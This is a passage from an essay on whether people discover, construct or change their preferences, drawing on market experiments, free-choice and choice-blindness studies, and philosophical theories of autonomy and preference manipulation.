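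Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, compared the two hypotheses using a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade. Two hundred students in Norwich each drank a 30 ml sample, then took part in six rounds of a market in which they could earn money by drinking 60 ml more. He assigned them at random to 32 markets of five or seven people. In each round, everybody stated the highest payment at which they would refuse to drink. The middle figure became the price, and those who had stated less drank the mixture and were paid that price.

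It is sometimes sensible for traders to follow a price, because they may hope to resell or may take the price as a clue to whether they will like the thing. Tufano ruled out resale by having people drink the mixture on the spot, and they had all tasted it already, so they had less reason to use the price as a clue. If they were discovering their own valuations, average valuations should have stayed similar across markets, since people were assigned to them at random. If prices were shaping their valuations, valuations should have become more similar within each market, and the averages should have diverged between markets.

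In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in what people asked, which is no more than one would expect by chance. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%. Within markets, people's figures had moved closer together. Tufano also estimated how far people moved towards the last price, using the rule

$$b_{t}=b_{t-1}+\theta\,(p_{t-1}-b_{t-1})$$

where $b_t$ is what a person asks in round $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is the price in the round before, and $\theta$ is the fraction of the gap that they close. His estimate of $\theta$ was 0.77. By this rule, someone who had asked for £1.00 and seen a price of 50p would next ask for about 61p, or slightly more with the small constant that he included in the estimate.

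The divergence between markets is better evidence than the estimate of $\theta$. A person who asks for too much by accident in one round will probably ask for less in the next, which looks like a move towards the price even if they ignored the price. Such accidents would not make whole markets diverge.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. Tufano notes that Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found no significant influence of prices on people's valuations. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found that price cues did shift valuations, and that the shifts lasted to varying degrees as people gained more market experience. Sugden recalls that when his own group tested the discovery hypothesis, violations of expected utility theory often persisted despite practice with real incentives.

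These results count against the idea that people already have exact valuations and discover them by trading. They do not show that anyone came to like vinegar more. A student who lowers her price from £1.00 to 61p may find the drink as disgusting as ever but have changed her mind about what she can reasonably charge for drinking it. She could have had a definite dislike of vinegar from the start without a definite idea of how much she should be paid to drink it.

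People may therefore have existing tastes to discover on some questions but not on others. In correspondence that Sugden published, Kahneman described an informal test in which he asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, then changed that answer after considering the lost cash. People who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. Both orders led to the same final answer, whereas Tufano's markets reached different outcomes.

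Kahneman found no such agreement when he asked people to choose between responses to a deadly disease. They chose one response when he described the outcomes as lives saved and another when he described them as lives lost, and when he showed them the conflict, they did not know what to say. By contrast, the gap in people's preferences about the theatre ticket, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term, seems to close in only one way, as it would if they already had a full ranking to discover. But this evidence is informal, and the question about cash might just be more persuasive to everyone.

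### Coffee, skiing and the magic button

Suppose an employer pays four people to drink coffee every morning, and they all keep drinking it after the payments stop. The first enjoyed it from the first sip. The second disliked it for a month and then came to enjoy it. The third still dislikes the taste but has noticed that coffee wakes her up. The fourth likes coffee no more than before, but pours a cup whenever he sits down at his desk.

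Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, would class these four cases as preference discovery, acquired taste, acquired instrumental behaviour and habit. The first person has made a preference update, if they are right that the liking existed before the sip, and the second has undergone preference change. The third has learned about the world and now has a derived preference for coffee. The fourth need not have changed his preferences. Psychologists treat a habit as a response triggered by a familiar setting, so someone who always cycles home after class may do so even on a day when they have plans elsewhere. Economists treat it as behaviour that past behaviour has made easier, as when a regular at a gym already knows where to park and when the pool is quiet.

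People can acquire a taste in several ways. They often come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly. They also stop noticing unpleasant features such as bitterness, and come to enjoy a flavour because something pleasant, such as the effect of caffeine, has regularly followed it. A coffee drinker who acquired the taste in this last way could end up enjoying even decaffeinated coffee, although the caffeine caused the change.

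Chapman and Gneezy separate acquired tastes from acquired instrumental behaviour by imagining a magic button that delivers an activity's outcome without the activity. The woman who drinks coffee to wake up would press a button that woke her up, and skip the coffee. Someone who had acquired the taste would still want a cup, and would happily drink good decaffeinated coffee with nobody watching. The test helps with coffee because alertness and flavour are easy to separate. It works less well for skiing, where the outcome might be fitness or the thrill. If a button could supply the thrill, a keen skier might press it, and we would have to conclude that she had never liked skiing for itself.

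The button also cannot distinguish a discovered taste from an acquired one. The first and second coffee drinkers have different pasts, but both now enjoy coffee for its own sake, so both would refuse to swap it for alertness.

Beginning skiers are often frightened and frustrated, and enjoy themselves only once they can ski well. Chapman and Gneezy think that developing the skill lets them discover a preference they already had. Stigler and Becker said something similar about music, but they assumed only a fixed taste for musical enjoyment, whereas Chapman and Gneezy attribute to the beginner a hidden preference for skiing itself.

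But the lessons may have created the liking, just as Ben's first bite may have created his. One could look for evidence by having an expert take beginners down the mountain in a steerable seat on skis before any lessons, so that they get the experience without needing the skill. If those who enjoyed the ride also enjoyed skiing a year later, and those who hated it still disliked skiing once they were competent, that would suggest that their tastes came before the lessons.

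One could also adapt Tufano's method and assign beginners at random to different instructors, resorts and companions. If prior tastes explain who ends up liking skiing, each group should have about the same proportion of enthusiasts once everyone is equally skilled. If most of one group loved skiing and most of another loathed it, something about the teaching or the companions must have made the difference. Equal proportions would be weaker evidence of prior tastes, because skiing well might itself create a similar liking in every group.

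Even a beginning skier who loved the ride may have shown only that she likes speed. She would then have learned a new way to get something she already liked, and her wish to ski would come from that more general taste.

### How people know what they want

Chapman and Gneezy allow that a person may have preferred not to eat raw fish until the first delicious bite of sushi, and say that the bite reveals "a preexisting but hidden preference" for it. These claims are consistent if the preference against raw fish came from a false belief that it would taste bad, and the hidden preference was a readiness to enjoy it. But Ben did not want raw fish in any ordinary sense before his bite, so the discovery view has to treat his readiness to enjoy it as a preference, or at least as the basis of one.

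Philosophers who write about self-knowledge mostly ask how people know what they want now. Krista Lawlor thinks they often infer it. A mother who wonders whether she wants another child may notice she lingers over her son's outgrown clothes and keeps imagining a baby, and conclude that she wants one, since that would explain what she has noticed. Alex Byrne thinks people usually think about the option rather than about themselves. Someone who asks whether she wants to go skiing considers whether skiing would be good. If it seems good, she concludes that she wants to go.

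Ben would not have learned from either method that he would enjoy raw fish, because he could know what he wanted and still be wrong about what he would enjoy. On Byrne's account, he would have considered the fish, seen nothing desirable about it and concluded correctly that he didn't want it. On Lawlor's account, he might have noticed that he kept looking at other people's plates, but curiosity would explain that just as well as a desire to eat the fish would.

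Perhaps people learn their tastes from pleasure and disgust much as they learn about the weather from clouds. A pleasant mouthful is then evidence of a taste, and like other evidence it is weaker if something else could have caused it. Suppose that one bite does not settle the matter for Ben, and that he has a 0.9 chance of enjoying it if he has a lasting taste for raw fish and a 0.2 chance if he has not. He began with a 0.3 probability that he had the taste. If he enjoys the bite, Bayes' theorem raises this to

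$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.66$$

If he had not eaten all day, he might have had a 0.8 chance of enjoying the bite even without the taste. Enjoying it would then raise his probability that he has the taste only to about 0.33, because hunger explains the enjoyment nearly as well.

This reasoning would explain why people say things like "I thought I wanted a big house, but I was wrong", as though they had been mistaken about a fact. But it does not show that there was such a fact. A man who believes that a ghost lives in his attic can correctly use Bayes' theorem to revise his beliefs about its habits after every creak, and still learn nothing about a ghost, because there isn't one. Similarly, Ben can learn about his tastes only if he has tastes for his beliefs to converge on.

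If someone keeps enjoying raw fish, whether he is full or hungry, alone or in company, his beliefs about whether he likes it will settle, and it would be perverse to deny that he now has the taste. But his beliefs would settle in the same way if the first few meals had created the taste rather than revealed it.

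## The view that choosing makes the preference

Ben may have had no preference about raw fish before he ate it. Many psychologists think that people often have no preference, even about familiar things, until a choice or question comes up. On this view, people then construct a preference from whatever they happen to think of, and they might have formed a different one if they had thought of other things or faced the question in another form.

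The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic came to this view through experiments on gambling. Many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small win to a bet with a poor chance of a large one, yet asked for more money to sell the second. Someone with a stored value for each bet would have ranked them the same way both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people choosing between bets think mostly about their chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little.

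Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. But nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball. An arbitrary number influenced the general level of the students' prices, while the students kept those prices in a sensible order, which is the pattern the title describes.

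Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis later tried the procedure with ordinary goods and found only very weak effects, so the $40 gap may be unusually large. Even taken at face value, the gap suggests that the students had no definite price in mind, not that they had no preference between the two devices.

The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat*, denying that people have hidden beliefs and desires they could discover by looking inward. He thinks they improvise each answer, and seem to have stable preferences because they treat their earlier answers as precedents. If so, a choice should influence later ones even if it was close to arbitrary.

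Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, looked for such an influence in the choices of 30 people. Each person stated what they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were more likely to repeat their choice if they had made fewer choices in between. Fixed tastes with an independent random error in each choice would not explain this, because the errors would reverse a choice as often after five other choices as after a hundred.

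Zylberberg and colleagues could predict the choices better by raising a snack's value each time a person chose it and lowering it each time they rejected it. The amount that worked best averaged 18 cents. They think people work out what a snack is worth to them while deciding, and that their state of mind carries over to later decisions. For example, someone who sees French fries may notice a craving for something salty and keep favouring salty snacks for a while.

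But cravings also come and go by themselves, so a drift in preferences doesn't show that choosing caused it. And a positive figure like the 18 cents could arise without any drift if the first prices were inaccurate, since each choice would then reveal a little more about what the person had liked all along. Psychologists overlooked this possibility for about fifty years in their best-known experiments on choosing.

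### Do people come to like what they choose?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm. People rate several things, such as household appliances, then choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the thing they chose higher than before and the thing they rejected lower. Psychologists add these two movements together and call the result the spread:

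$$\text{spread}=(r_2^{c}-r_1^{c})-(r_2^{x}-r_1^{x})$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ratings before and after the choice, $c$ marks the thing chosen and $x$ the thing rejected.

Most psychologists explained the spread by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can feel better by coming to like it less. Daryl Bem thought that people infer what they like from what they do, much as an onlooker would, so the spread didn't require any discomfort. A woman who sees that she took the kettle concludes that she must prefer it. On Festinger's account her preference has changed, while on Bem's she has formed a new, possibly false belief about what she prefers.

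Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would produce a positive spread on average even if nobody's tastes changed. They assumed only that people's ratings and choices both depend partly on their tastes, and that the ratings are not perfectly accurate.

Suppose Fay likes one art print at 7 out of 10 and another at 5. Her ratings are sometimes a point too high or too low, and in the first round she happens to rate both prints 6. Because the ratings are tied, the experimenter asks her to choose between the prints, and she takes the one she likes at 7. In the second round her errors are as likely to go up as down, so on average she rates the chosen print 7 and the rejected one 5. The spread is (7 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 2. Her liking for both prints has not changed, but the spread makes it look as if she talked herself into liking the one she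 took.

Fay might also choose carelessly. If she takes the print she likes better with probability $p$, the average spread is

$$2p+(-2)(1-p)=4p-2$$

The average is 2 if she always takes the print she likes more, 1.2 if she takes it four times in five, and 0 if she picks at random. It would also be 0 if the experimenter ignored her choice and tossed a coin to decide which print to count as "chosen". Her choice shows which print she already liked more, a difference that her first ratings did not show.

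Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two stickers they had rated equally, A and B. Children who rejected B then chose between B and C, a third sticker with the same rating, and took B only 37% of the time. The experimenters expected 50% if the children's preferences had not changed, so they concluded that rejecting a sticker had made it less attractive. But a child who likes the stickers even slightly unequally could rank them in six ways, and three of these fit with choosing A over B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of those three, so children whose preferences never changed should take B only about a third of the time.

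Izuma and Murayama simulated Brehm's experiment 10,000 times in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013). In each run, ten simulated people with fixed tastes rated 80 items, chose between pairs and rated the items again, making random errors at every step. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items moved apart after choices between equally rated items, but hardly at all after choices between an attractive item and an unattractive one. Dissonance theorists had treated this contrast as evidence for their theory, because an easy choice gives people little to feel uncomfortable about.

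The simulation also matched the theory's more detailed predictions. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from lower ratings for the rejected item, and when both were unattractive, most came from higher ratings for the chosen one. Rating errors alone can explain this. An item with a very high first rating has probably benefited from an error, so its second rating tends to be lower. We should expect the rating to fall further if the person rejects the item and less if they choose it.

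Izuma and Murayama also found that the false spread shrank as the simulated people made more errors in choosing. A bigger prize might therefore increase the spread in a real experiment by getting people to choose more carefully, without changing their tastes.

### How much is left after the correction

Chen and Risen estimated the size of the artifact by having 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice after the first ranking, and half after the second. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places when it came after. A choice can't affect an earlier ranking, so only the difference of 0.45 places might be an effect of choosing, and it was small enough to be due to chance.

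The students in that study had made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters, so perhaps they had little to rationalise. Chen and Risen therefore told another 100 students they would definitely get the print they chose. This time the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. A difference that large would arise about 6% of the time if choosing had no effect, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

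Sharot and colleagues dealt with the artifact by having people make choices that could not reflect their tastes. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to pick one anyway. The screen actually showed only nonsense strings, for two milliseconds. People then rated the destination they believed they had picked more highly than before, but their ratings didn't change when a computer picked for them.

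Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the artifact and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments had found 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found *d* = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that selective publication explained the result. With an effect of that size, a random person who had chosen would show more spread than a random person in the control group about 61% of the time.

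The two corrected estimates are compatible, because four studies can't measure the size of an effect precisely, and Izuma and Murayama's interval ran from 0.10 to 0.42. Both estimates imply that the traditional experiments exaggerated the effect. The higher one might still be slightly inflated if some of the corrections were incomplete. Izuma and Murayama criticised a method in which people never choose directly between the two items of interest, because people's choices between each item and a third one can still reveal which of the two they like more.

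In *Does choice change preferences?*, the economists Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023) tested the effect of "mere choice" with real money. They randomised people's initial choices between lotteries without deceiving them, and registered their plans in advance. In a large online experiment, they found no support for the idea that choosing a lottery makes people want it more.

This result need not conflict with the meta-analysis. A lottery has stated prizes and probabilities, so people can work out what it is worth to them each time they see it, whereas a print or a holiday leaves them more room to find new merits. Alternatively, real money may discourage people from answering just to seem consistent. In that case, part of the effect in the other studies would be a change in what people say, not in what they want. An experiment that paid people for their choices between prints, as well as between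 lotteries, could help decide between these explanations.

### Getting the opposite of what one chose

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick to separate what people chose from what they believed they had chosen. Forty people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of those six, she had secretly swapped in the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed strange. For the other swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

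The participants then chose from all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. They chose the same face as before for 93.3% of the pairs from normal trials, but for only 56.6% of the pairs from trials with a swap. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so in most of those cases they now chose the face they had first rejected. Finally, they rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one after normal trials, but only 0.2 points higher after swaps.

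Chen and Risen's objection doesn't explain the difference between 93.3% and 56.6%, because the swaps did not depend on what people liked. But a similar objection applies to the 43.8% figure. People with a strong preference are presumably more likely to notice a swap, so the undetected swaps probably include many pairs where people had little preference to begin with. Johansson and colleagues were therefore right to base their main analysis on all the swaps, including those that people noticed.

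People also tend to like things more after looking at them for longer, and a swap gave them extra time with the rejected face. To test whether this explained the change in preference, Johansson and colleagues had 20 people look at rejected faces for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected them. These people later repeated their original choice for 78.3% of those pairs, compared with about 61.6% among 20 people who had experienced swaps, so the extra time can't be the whole explanation.

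All of this took place in a single session, and few people care which of two strangers is more attractive. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar trick with political opinions, tried first on 140 people and then on another 232. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve policy statements, one of which was that the Swedish state should take over elementary schools from local municipalities. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own.

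They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The table shows how often their later answers were on the opposite side from their original ones.

| | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
| Answers that the tablet left alone | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |

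In each cell, the first figure comes from the first experiment and the second from its repetition.

As with the faces, the accepted answers are a biased sample, because people had been less confident about them from the start than about the answers they corrected. Counting every altered answer makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. Within minutes, people had moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than they had on questions with unaltered answers. A week later, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

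Strandberg and colleagues asked half of the participants to explain their answers and the other half only to read them out. When participants accepted an altered answer, the views of those who explained it shifted about ten points more within minutes. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing arguments for a position makes people adopt it more firmly. But those who explained their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, about 55% compared with 45%. Perhaps looking for reasons helped people with firm views notice the mistake, so that the altered answers this group still accepted were on questions where their views were weak. Across all altered answers, the extra shift from explaining was smaller and not statistically significant.

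Most political opinions of this kind are derived preferences. Someone who wants the state to run the schools probably wants this because they expect it to help children. After defending the opposite view, they may change their mind about which system works better but still want good schools just as much. The faces are a better test of whether tastes can change, since people don't usually find a face attractive because of what they expect it to achieve.

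### Making up one's mind

Some philosophers think that people partly settle what they want by interpreting it. Charles Taylor holds that many desires start out vague, and that putting one into words makes it more definite in a way that depends on the words. Suppose a doctor feels restless at work. She may want a harder job if she comes to see this as boredom, or an easier one if she comes to see it as exhaustion. She may have had no definite desire before she interpreted the feeling. Taylor still doesn't think she can make an interpretation true just by accepting it, because she can deceive herself.

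Richard Moran has a related view of how people know their own minds. A woman who asks herself whether she wants to go skiing considers the reasons for going, as on Alex Byrne's account. But Moran thinks she is making up her mind, and can know what she wants because the decision is hers. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, explain why choice blindness is a problem for this view. If people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, giving reasons does not guarantee that they know what they chose.

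Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett illustrate this with Helena, who chooses a blue dress over a grey one because it is brighter. The shop assistant puts the grey dress in her bag by mistake. At home, Helena believes that she chose the grey dress and tells her flatmate that it is the more elegant of the two. On the "choice error" reading, Helena has misidentified her choice and credits herself with a preference she doesn't have. On the "choice change" reading, her belief that she chose the grey dress has led her to prefer it. She is then right about her current preference and wrong only in thinking that she already had it in the shop.

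They favour choice change in at least some cases. We usually believe people who sincerely say what they prefer and can give reasons for it, even if they said something different earlier. Choice change also predicts that Helena would pick the grey dress if she went back to the shop, and Johansson's participants did often pick the swapped face again.

That prediction doesn't settle the matter, because someone who was mistaken about her taste would also pick the grey dress. She would choose it because she believed she liked it better, just as Ben refused raw fish while believing he would dislike it. Rating the faces separately doesn't fully solve this problem, since a rating can also express a belief about oneself.

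As with the mistaken letter about a friend's death, it would help to tell Helena about the assistant's mistake and see whether she wanted the blue dress back. Strandberg and colleagues told people about the trick only after the final survey, so their results don't show how many would have kept their new opinions once they knew.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also discuss experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons had a less lasting effect. People who listed reasons for how their romantic relationship was going came to describe it differently. In a related study, people who had given reasons were worse than others at predicting their relationship's future. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that people already had feelings about their partners but no existing attitude to the strangers in the photographs. Giving reasons might then make a preference firmer when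 it has little to compete with.

### Finding out by thinking harder

Discovery theorists can explain at least some of the spread without saying that choosing alters tastes. Suppose Fay definitely likes one print more than the other but has only a rough idea of how much she likes each. When she has to choose, she looks more closely and remembers that she soon tires of bright colours. Her second ratings differ from her first because they are more accurate, so she has made a preference update. Lee and Daunizeau proposed a model of this kind, in which people refine their estimates when two options seem about equally good.

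If people refine their estimates in order to choose, their ratings of the options should spread apart before they finish choosing. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested this with 178 people, who rated 100 snacks, chose one from each of 50 pairs, and then rated them all again. One group also rated both snacks in a pair just before clicking on the one they preferred, and their ratings had already spread by 4.0 points out of 100. Another group chose by rating one snack higher instead of clicking, and their ratings spread by 6.5 points. In the final ratings, the spread was only about 2 points in both groups.

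Lee and Holyoak used simulations to argue that these results are not just the artifact Chen and Risen described. They also found that people's final ratings fitted their choices better than their first ratings did. One would expect this if people had learned something by deliberating, but also if choosing had changed their tastes. The timing is more informative, because if people's ratings spread apart before they commit themselves, the spread cannot come only from a need to feel better about a choice already made.

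Refinement does not explain why about half or more of the spread then disappeared. If Fay has found a more accurate estimate of how much she likes a print, she has no reason to go back towards the old one. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people may exaggerate the difference while deciding, because this makes the decision easier, and stop exaggerating afterwards. The group with the larger spread also had a more mundane reason to exaggerate, since they had to rate a snack higher to choose it.

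Refinement also does not easily explain the imaginary choices between holidays, where people had nothing to deliberate about when they chose. We also would not expect thinking harder about two faces to make people switch to whichever one the experimenter had handed them. A discovery theorist could reply that searching for reasons led people to notice features of the swapped face that they did find attractive. One could test this by asking people to list the good points of a face they knew they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues' control group only looked at the rejected faces. If listing good points changed preferences as much as the card trick did, people would not need to believe they had chosen a face to come to prefer it.

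### When there was no preference to find

Suppose Fay rates the same print anywhere from 4 to 8, depending on her mood and what she notices. A discovery theorist could say that her true rating is 6 and that the ratings she gives are inaccurate. Someone who thinks she constructs her preferences could say that there is no exact figure and that each rating expresses her taste equally well. After she has chosen the print and lived with it for a month, she might rate it 7 every time. Her ratings would look the same whether she had estimated an existing preference more accurately or settled one that had been open.

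If Fay had no definite preference before she chose, she did not make a preference update, because she had nothing to be wrong about. "Preference change" is closer, since she gained a preference, but it suggests that a new taste replaced an old one, as when Clara's illness replaced her dislike of raw fish with a liking for it. Fay may have liked good drawing and calm colours all along, and had to choose between a print with better drawing and one with calmer colours. Either choice would have suited her existing tastes. By choosing, she decided how much each feature would count, which her tastes had not settled.

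Johansson and colleagues think it is hard to accept that choice blindness occurs because people had no real preferences to begin with. Their participants repeated 93.3% of their choices in normal trials, and in an earlier study people missed about half of the reversals in their answers to prominent moral questions. It would be strange if half of the Swedish population had no views on such questions. But the 93.3% figure does not purely measure what people liked beforehand, because in normal trials, too, the experimenter presented a face as their choice and asked them to defend it, which could have strengthened a weak preference.

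People can also be partly decided. Strandberg and colleagues' participants corrected about half of the false answers, and over the following week they returned to their original side on many of the others. This suggests that they already had views, though ones held loosely enough for a false record to shift them temporarily. Someone might definitely want good schools but have no settled opinion about which level of government should run them.

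Whether Fay has reason to regret her earlier choice also depends on whether her preference was open. Ben's past refusals made him miss meals he would have enjoyed, but Clara's did not. If Fay had no definite preference between the two prints a year ago, turning down the one she now owns neither followed nor went against her preference, and she has no reason to regret it just because she would choose differently now.

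## The view that what matters is how a preference came about

If an illness gave Clara her taste for raw fish, nobody wronged her. If a restaurant owner secretly drugged her food until she liked raw fish, she might have the same taste, but most people would object to how she got it. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or governing oneself, therefore care more about whether someone came to want a thing in an acceptable way than about whether they learned what they preferred or their preference changed.

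A change of taste can be harmless. Children who hate olives often grow into adults who love them, and no one has wronged them. Learning can be harmful when someone else selects what a person learns. A man who doesn't want his sister to move to Glasgow might tell her about every burglary there and nothing else. Each report is true, so she learns about the city while her tastes stay the same. But she decides to stay at home only because he chose what she would hear, and she would have good reason to resent that.

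A discovery theorist might doubt that growing up changes tastes, since children could have their adult values in a hidden form. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, replies that this would be true only if a child's values could develop in just one way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to think that the state needs a monopoly on force to keep the peace. If the outcome depends on experience, the child did not already have either view. The example is imperfect because both adults could share the child's fundamental preference against violence and disagree only about what reduces it. Ammann's better argument is that people have limited minds and keep meeting things they had never been able to imagine, so they can't have had a hidden attitude to all of them.

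Nobody chooses all their tastes from scratch, and a test of how people form preferences has to allow for that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant creating one's desires out of nothing. Autonomy may require only that people can assess their desires critically.

### Four changes of mind about fish

Grace prefers steak to fish until a friend argues that raising cattle does far more harm than fishing. She thinks the argument over, finds it sound and comes to want fish instead.

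Hugo dislikes raw fish but eats it at work dinners to be polite. For a month, the restaurant owner secretly adds a mood-lifting drug to his food. Hugo comes to love raw fish and still loves it after the owner stops.

Iris loves raw fish but moves to a mountain village where nobody sells it. Within a year she no longer wants it. She hasn't noticed that the move contributed to this, and she tells her friends that raw fish is overrated.

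Jack dislikes raw fish and wishes he liked it. He takes a pill that he knows will give him the taste, and it works.

Grace's new preference is derived, because it rests on a wish to avoid harm and a belief about cattle. The other three have undergone preference change. If only the difference between learning and change mattered, we should judge Jack's case as we judge Hugo's. But most people would probably see nothing wrong in what happened to Grace or Jack, object to what happened to Hugo, and be unsure about Iris.

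### Wanting to have the desire

One proposal is that a desire is a person's own if they want to have it. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have some desire a second-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but may have no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

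Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he can sensibly complain that a force other than himself made him do it, even though the craving is his. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He can't help taking the drug, but Frankfurt thinks that he takes it of his own free will.

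This explains how someone can act on their own desire and still feel it is alien to them, as some patients do with desires that appear during treatment. It also explains why Jack's pill seems acceptable, since the pill gave him a desire he wanted to have.

But a manipulator can implant the endorsement too. Suppose the restaurant owner's drug makes Hugo love raw fish and also makes him glad that he does. Hugo now resembles the willing addict. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction somebody else deliberately caused. He says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light.

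That is a reasonable answer to a question about responsibility, which was Frankfurt's concern, but it leaves open whether the other person did wrong by creating the desire. Frankfurt's account covers only how a person's desires fit together now, so it cannot be a complete test of how preferences come about. He also allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought.

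The test can also reject desires that seem entirely a person's own. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't, which can happen without any manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) traces the problem to an ambiguity in "identifying" with a desire. If it means admitting that one has the desire, people can identify with an addiction, but if it means approving of the desire, they fail to identify with many of their real faults. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, responds to related cases by distinguishing two forms of endorsement and arguing that both contribute to autonomy.

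### Accepting the history

John Christman instead considers how a desire developed. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired their ability to reflect. Hugo would surely have resisted if he had seen the owner drugging his food, so his taste fails the test even though he enjoys it. Tastes acquired while growing up can pass, since most adults can look back on how they came to like olives without wishing they had stopped it.

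This test has the advantage of relying on the person's own attitude to the process rather than on a list of approved methods. But the process may itself have produced that attitude. Suppose the owner also spends the month convincing Hugo that drugging a friend's dinner is a harmless joke. Hugo could then reflect on the whole story calmly, with all the facts, and not mind.

Relying on Hugo's earlier attitude would avoid this difficulty but create another. If Dietrich and List's racist had foreseen that befriending his neighbour would make him lose his racism, he might have ended the friendship. His new attitude would then fail Christman's test if we judge it by what he wanted beforehand, but few people would think the neighbour had wronged him.

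Alfred Mele uses a story about two philosophers to argue that it matters how people came to have their values. Ann works exceptionally hard because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more articles from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly erase her competing values and implant Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her devotion. Ann and Beth now have the same values and endorse them equally, so their present attitudes alone cannot be used to distinguish them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she could not practically shed. He makes an exception for people who arrange such a change themselves, which would cover Jack.

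The man who talked about burglaries is a problem for Mele's account because he relied on his sister's capacities rather than bypassing them. She had to weigh what he told her and draw sensible conclusions from it. Clara's illness raises the opposite problem, since it bypassed her capacities but nobody did anything wrong. Mele could reply that Clara isn't autonomous with respect to raw fish, just as Beth isn't with respect to philosophy. That may be right, but then whether a preference is autonomous is a separate question from whether somebody has a complaint about it, and we need more than a theory of autonomy to answer the second.

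### Sour grapes

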